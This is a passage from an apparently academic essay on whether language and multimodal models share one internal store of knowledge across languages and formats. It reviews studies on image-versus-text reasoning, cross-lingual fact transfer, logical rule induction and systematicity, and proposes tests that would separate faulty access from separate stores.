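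Sun and colleagues also classified 4,195 errors from all the models. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of the errors on text and 16.7% of those on images, while the shares for factual recall and reasoning hardly changed. They conclude that images suppress the models' reasoning effort but leave their knowledge intact. The shares alone can't establish this, because if a model makes more errors overall and the share of recall errors stays the same, the number of recall errors also rises.

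Their retraining experiment is more convincing. They collected Qwen3-VL's own correct solutions to text problems, paired them with images of those problems, and briefly trained the language model on the pairs without changing the image encoder. Accuracy on mathematics images rose from 30.7% to 92.7%. When they trained on general-knowledge questions instead, the gap between text and images in mathematics still fell from 62.9 to 8.6 points. The model must already have been able to do the arithmetic, and failed only because it did not usually work through problems presented as images.

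### Sounds and pictures that lead to different answers

Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, looked for where inside a model the answers to two versions of the same question diverge. They tested three models that accept sound, pictures and text, including Gemma 4 E4B, on questions from *XModBench* (2025), a benchmark that presents the same content in different forms. Each question had four lettered options, and its evidence came either as a recording or as an image.

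At the position where the model is about to answer, Cho and Park found three directions from which a probe could read the chosen letter, using the same directions for sounds and images. In the final layer, the probe was right 94–99.7% of the time. The directions also affect the model's answers. When the researchers pushed only the sound state or only the image state along them, 77–100% of previously matching answers no longer matched, compared with 5–25% when they pushed both states in the same way.

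The models therefore put their answers to sounds and images into a common form, and the disagreement arises earlier. But this common form may contain only a letter from A to D, which reveals little about how the model represented the sound or the image. Cho and Park also found two other directions that predicted which questions would produce disagreement, but pushing the states along them changed the answers no more than random pushes did. They accept that these directions may partly reflect how difficult or ambiguous a question is.

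### Facts learned in another language

A model's matching answers in English and Chinese are weak evidence of a common store of facts, because it may have learned each fact separately in both languages. A test of transfer between languages needs facts that appeared in only one language in the model's training data. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and Malkin (2025) looked for such facts in Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. They wrote questions in the article's language, translated them into the other 11 and put them to eight models without supplying the article. Even the best models struggled in the other languages with questions they could answer well in the original one.

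The design assumes that Wikipedia coverage reflects which facts are prominent in each language. But a model may have learned a fact from a Hindi newspaper even if Hindi Wikipedia has no article about it, and a correct answer would then exaggerate the transfer. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) controls the source more directly. It further trains a model on documents about 80 subjects from film, music and sport, all in one language, then tests it on those subjects in other languages.

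*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) goes further and controls what the model does not read. The researchers continued a model's training on Persian text from which they had removed every mention of certain people and things. They then asked in Persian for facts about these that the model had learned in English. The transfer score was 39.9%, so some of the knowledge was available in Persian but most of it wasn't. On the facts in the comparison group, accuracy was 24.4%, slightly below the 26.0% that the study treats as the floor for a model without the relevant knowledge. If the same floor applies to the transfer score, correcting for it leaves only about 19%:

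(0.399 − 0.260) / (1 − 0.260) ≈ 0.19

The original English model did no better on the facts that transferred than on those that didn't, which suggests that the transferred facts weren't simply easier to guess.

This result counts against the simplest version of the prediction, which says that once the model has learned a fact in one language, the fact is available in every language. But it doesn't show that the model stores English and Persian facts separately, because the researchers had removed every Persian mention of the subjects, and the model may never have seen their names in Persian script. A person who knows a lot about a composer could fail in the same way if the name were written in an unfamiliar alphabet.

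### Learning logical rules from examples

A language of thought should also support logical inference. To compare language models with people on this, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, used a task that Steven Piantadosi and colleagues had given to human participants in 2016. The learner sees small sets of objects that differ in size, colour and shape, has to work out which are "wudsy" according to an unstated rule, and is told the right answers after each set. Of the 112 rules, 34 combined features of a single object, as in "blue or small, but not both", and 78 depended on the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object". People saw pictures, while the language models received descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle".

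The first experiment measured accuracy. Loo and colleagues compared the models with people, and later with a symbolic model that starts with logical operators, combines them into possible rules and estimates how probable each rule is. These are the scores for the last quarter of the objects, when learners had seen the most evidence:

| | Rules about single objects | Rules about the whole set |
|---|---|---|
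| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| Symbolic model | 99.4% | 88.1% |

In the second experiment, GPT-4 also stated the rule it was using. For rules about single objects, its stated rules matched its own labels 96.3% of the time, but its final rule was equivalent to the true one in only 44% of cases, compared with 82% for the symbolic model. It tended to string features together, and it couldn't find a good approximation to any of the three "either but not both" rules that Loo and colleagues list. For rules about the whole set, it never found a rule equivalent to the true one.

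In the third experiment, Loo and colleagues tested whether a language model learns as people do. They trained about 2% of Gemma 7B's weights to match people's responses, then tested the model on new lists of objects. It accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's responses, a better fit than the symbolic model's. A version trained on the correct answers was highly accurate but accounted for only 57.6%. In the fourth experiment, the fit was as good on 20 rules that the researchers had left out of the training. It did not extend to two rules about whether an object had the most common or the least common colour in its set, a comparison that no other rule involved. The training therefore seems to have affected how the model used particular logical components, not just its answers to particular rules.

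Loo and colleagues argue that if having logical concepts is part of what makes something a language of thought, some language models meet that criterion. They add that these models may not merely implement the symbolic theory, since they fit people's behaviour better than the theory does and produce different rules.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that inference be automatic and independent of natural language, so the best evidence comes from creatures and mental processes that don't rely on words. Gemma meets part of this requirement, because it assigned a probability to "True" without writing out any steps. Independence from language is harder to meet, because the models received every object as an English phrase and had learned from text full of "and", "or" and "not". They might have inferred the rules with an operator that applies to any content, or with patterns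 they had learned for English descriptions.

In a more demanding version, researchers would teach Gemma's multimodal successors a rule through pictures and test them on words, then do the reverse. Success would make it less likely that the rule depended on English phrasing. But as Piccinini points out, a network can behave as if it used "or" and "not" without having a symbol for either, so researchers would still have to look for the operator in the hidden states.

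### What systematic behaviour implies about architecture

Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity argument is the best-known attempt to infer cognitive structure from behaviour. They conclude that thoughts have constituents, because constituents would explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, whereas a network without constituents could have either ability without the other.

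This is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how plausible the alternative explanations are. A network that had learned "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" as two unrelated items would still pass a test on both. Researchers therefore keep some combinations out of the training data, so that a network might, for example, learn a word only as a subject and then have to interpret it as an object.

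Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers were nearly perfect at putting familiar words into familiar structures in early tests, but failed almost completely on new structures, such as more deeply nested phrases. Later research traced some of these failures to accidental patterns in the test material, and transformers improved considerably when researchers removed those patterns. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small artificial languages so that it learned to infer a new language's rules from a few examples. It matched people's accuracy and made similar errors. Critics replied that it failed on trivial variations, such as more repetitions than appeared in its training.

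Even perfect scores wouldn't settle which architecture a system has. Maps support something like systematicity without being sentences, and training on enough combinations might produce systematic behaviour in a system with no general rule. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues treat full systematicity as very good evidence for a language of thought, but not as a requirement, and Fodor called it a contingent feature of thought. So a failure of systematicity wouldn't refute the hypothesis either, especially as people aren't perfectly systematic.

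Consistency across languages and formats is limited evidence for a common store. A model with separate English and Chinese stores would give consistent answers if both contained the same facts, just as two separate chess solvers would agree on every problem if both played perfectly. A model with one common store could also give inconsistent answers if some ways of accessing it were unreliable. A system can fail to use information it holds, as CLIP does when it fails to match captions to pictures even though its vectors contain the relevant bindings.

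### Faulty access or separate stores

Overall accuracy can't separate these explanations, but the pattern of errors might. Suppose researchers teach a model 100 invented facts in English only and find that it can answer 40 of the questions in Persian. They could then run three further tests:

| Test | One store with faulty access | Separate stores |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for each fact in several Persian wordings | Different facts come out each time | The same 60 facts stay missing |
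| Improve the model's reading of Persian with unrelated text | Many of the missing facts become available | The missing facts stay missing |
| Replace a fact with a new one, in English only | The Persian answer changes too, whenever the model can reach the fact | The Persian answer stays the same |

In the first test, if each wording of a question has an independent 40% chance of reaching the fact, at least one of five wordings will reach it in 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, of cases. If the Persian store instead contains only 40 of the facts, five wordings will still find only 40. The questions should be open-ended, because a model given four options would often be right by luck.

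Translating a Persian question into English, or transcribing an image before answering, would improve the answers under either explanation, because it also sends the question to the store that has the facts. The recovery of Qwen3-VL's accuracy after transcription therefore doesn't help decide between them. Its recovery after retraining is better evidence for faulty access, because the model still received images and improved on a kind of problem that the training didn't include. However, the retrained skill was multi-step reasoning, and the result might not hold for stored facts.

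A low score for being right in both formats doesn't show that knowledge is separate either. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025) tested the same cultural facts in words and through images. GPT-4o was right on 63.4% of the questions in words, 92.0% with images and 60.8% in both formats. The paper takes the last figure as a sign of fragility, but that figure couldn't have been higher than the 63.4% GPT-4o got right in words. GPT-4o also got nearly all of those questions right with an image. It got many others right only with an image, perhaps because the images contained useful hints.

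When a model fails to recall a fact it learned in another language, the evidence is compatible with either the fact being missing or the model being unable to access it. The changes that Harrasse and colleagues found in the late layers after further training in one language suggest that access is often the problem. But an access failure can persist even when the question is reworded. If the model doesn't recognise a name in Persian script, rewording the rest of the question won't help, and the fact will seem to be missing. Researchers could test for this by writing only the name in Latin letters and leaving the rest of the question in Persian. If the model then answered correctly, it would already have had the fact.
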